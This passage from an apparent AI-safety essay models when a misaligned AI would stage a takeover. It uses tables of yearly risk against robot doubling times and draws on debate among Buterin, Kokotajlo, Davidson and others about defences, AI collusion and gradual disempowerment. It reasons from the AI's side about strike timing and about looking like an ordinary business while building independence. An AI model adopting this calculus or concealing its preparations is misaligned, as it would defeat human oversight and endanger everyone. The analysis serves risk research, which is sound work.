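With a yearly risk of 5%, ten doublings and no starting delay, waiting costs the AI 40% of its chances if each doubling takes a year, but only 12% if each takes three months. The next table varies the yearly risk:

| Yearly risk | Three-month doublings (2.5 years) | One-year doublings (10 years) | Two-year doublings (20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 12% | 40% | 64% |
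| 10% | 23% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 43% | 89% | 99% |

Suppose an attempt after independence would succeed 95% of the time. With a yearly risk of 5% and one-year doublings, the chance of success from waiting is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. An AI that cared only about success would strike early if it thought an early strike had a better than 57% chance of succeeding. That threshold is 84% with three-month doublings and 34% with two-year doublings.

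But slower growth doesn't make an early strike more likely to work. An AI with only a 10% chance of success would do better to wait, even for twenty years. If peaceful cooperation would give it 40% of what it could gain from a takeover, then with two-year doublings it would prefer cooperation to both waiting and striking early at those odds. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on takeover being very easy by many different routes, and that the AI's choice becomes much more complicated if it isn't.

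The AI could strike at any point between now and full independence. If it faces a 5% yearly risk of losing the opportunity, waiting another year is worthwhile if that multiplies its chance of success by more than 1.053, for example by raising it from 50% to above 52.6%. If robots double every three months, each doubling has to raise the chance by only about 1.3% in relative terms. If they double every two years, each has to raise it by about 11%. A fast build-out could therefore make it worthwhile for an AI to keep waiting even if each doubling helped only slightly.

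**Risks after a strike.** The model has so far included no risk of the AI losing power after a successful early strike, but the AI would still depend on people until it had built enough robots. Suppose it faced a 1% chance each year of losing power through revolt or sabotage during that time. With one-year doublings, an early strike would then need a 63% chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 57%. If the yearly chance were 5%, the same as the risk while waiting, the strike would need a 95% chance of success, however long each doubling took. Slow growth favours an early strike only if ruling over people is safer for the AI than waiting.

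The yearly risk would probably change over time. It might fall as people came to trust the AI, or rise as researchers got better at detecting its aims. AI companies also replace their models often, so a system whose successors had different aims might face a yearly risk far above 5%. Some risks could depend on the size of the build-out rather than its duration, since a tenfold increase in robots might alarm people whether it took one year or five. If the risk were 5% per doubling, ten doublings would add up to a risk of about 40% at any speed.

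A long delay before robots can do the work narrows the gap in risk between fast and slow doublings. With a 5% yearly risk and no delay, the total risk over ten doublings is 12% if each takes three months and 40% if each takes a year. A five-year delay raises those figures to 32% and 54%. The slow first doubling in Binder's transition model has a similar effect.

Forethought warns that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover involve new physical infrastructure. This is consistent with the model, in which fast growth makes an AI more willing to wait, but the wait may last only two or three years. Slow growth is safer for people if early strikes would probably fail, but it may be more dangerous if they would probably succeed. We can't tell which case applies from the doubling time alone.

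### What people could do in the meantime

Human-run industry would also be growing while an AI waited. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this argument in a July 2025 reply to AI 2027. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin objects that in AI 2027 the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though the scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to protect ordinary buildings and computer systems by then.

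Buterin doesn't expect these defences to give people a clean victory. They might still prevent an attack by making it likely to fail at least partly, since an AI already in a powerful position would have a lot to lose. In the illustrative model, with a 5% yearly risk, one-year doublings and peaceful cooperation worth 40% as much as a takeover, an AI with a 60% chance of succeeding early would strike, because waiting would be worth only 57%. If better defences halved its chance of success at every stage, striking early would be worth 30% and waiting 28%, so the AI would do best to cooperate.

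Buterin's argument fails if the leading AI already controls local security everywhere, can disable other countries' defences at once, or dominates public information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Avoiding all three would be hard if governments and companies all rely on the same few AI systems. Another commenter similarly objected that an alliance of misaligned AIs would be designing the defences and could design them badly. Davidson replied that this would risk people noticing the failure.

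Kokotajlo accepts that defences might stop a sudden, total victory, but doubts the defenders would win the war that followed. In AI 2027, a country such as France would eventually face robot armies built in both the United States and China. Kokotajlo also expects leading companies to merge with or crush their rivals, and thinks even a friendly AI only six months behind would probably lose. Davidson disagrees, arguing that a six-month lead should matter less because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

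How much a six-month lead is worth depends on how fast industry is growing:

| Doubling time of industrial output | Size advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |

Davidson's argument is therefore convincing for the early stages of an industrial explosion, when output is growing slowly, and Kokotajlo's for the later ones. Buterin similarly argues in an 80,000 Hours interview that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead becomes a larger one. The table leaves out superior planning and technology, though. An AI that was six months ahead during an intelligence explosion could have much better ideas than its rivals, even if its factories were hardly larger.

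Having several powerful AIs would help people only if some of the AIs sided with them. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or countries would be little comfort if AI systems everywhere cooperated against humanity. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Lukas Finnveden similarly expects several misaligned superintelligences to split the gains. Davidson asks why none of them would prefer a deal with people, whose courts and other institutions can make promises more credible. An AI that made such a deal could also expose the others. Finnveden answers that people probably wouldn't offer a large share of future resources and might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Another commenter doubts that people could enforce a deal with a superintelligence.

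This disagreement is hard to resolve because it depends on the aims of AI systems that don't exist yet. Karnofsky suggests in a comment on the repost of the Cold Takes article that similar training might give these systems similar goals. A reader objected that even a small difference in goals between very powerful AIs could break up their alliance. The reader also expected people to unite after a clear warning, because a takeover would be bad for almost everyone, but conceded that humanity's record on global problems is far from perfect.

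An AI working toward industrial independence would leave physical evidence, which helps defenders. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that a near-term AI attempting takeover would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. Watching works best while few robots exist. Once companies are automating mines, power stations and chip plants as fast as they can, an AI preparing for independence might look much like an ordinary business. Cotra also warns against waiting for full independence before taking precautions.

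### Taking over without force

People may hand so much of the economy to AI systems that no AI needs to stage a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could weaken human influence over economies, cultures and states without any abrupt takeover. People influence all three partly through voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need them. A government that needs workers and taxpayers has a reason to listen to them. If machines do the work and produce the revenue, that reason weakens.

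Many wealthy people do no work and still have plenty of influence, so people can lose their jobs without losing power. They could keep control of a fully automated economy by owning it and voting on how to use it. But ownership and votes matter only as long as courts, police and armies enforce them. If AI systems ran those institutions too, people would keep control only as long as the AI systems continued to obey them.

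An AI could find lawful growth more attractive than a coup because it avoids the risk of a failed attack and people would help pay for it. An AI that could earn most of what it wanted through trade might never have a reason to use force. That could be much better for people than a violent takeover, or it could lead to the same loss of control more slowly.

The doubling time affects how quickly people lose the practical ability to reverse course. Suppose AI systems run a sector that produces 1% of today's output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Shutting the sector down at the start would cut total output by 1%. After 6.6 years it would cut output by half, and after ten years by 91%. With two-year doublings, the sector would reach those shares after about 13 and 20 years. People could still have the legal right to switch the machines off, but using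 it would get harder with each doubling.
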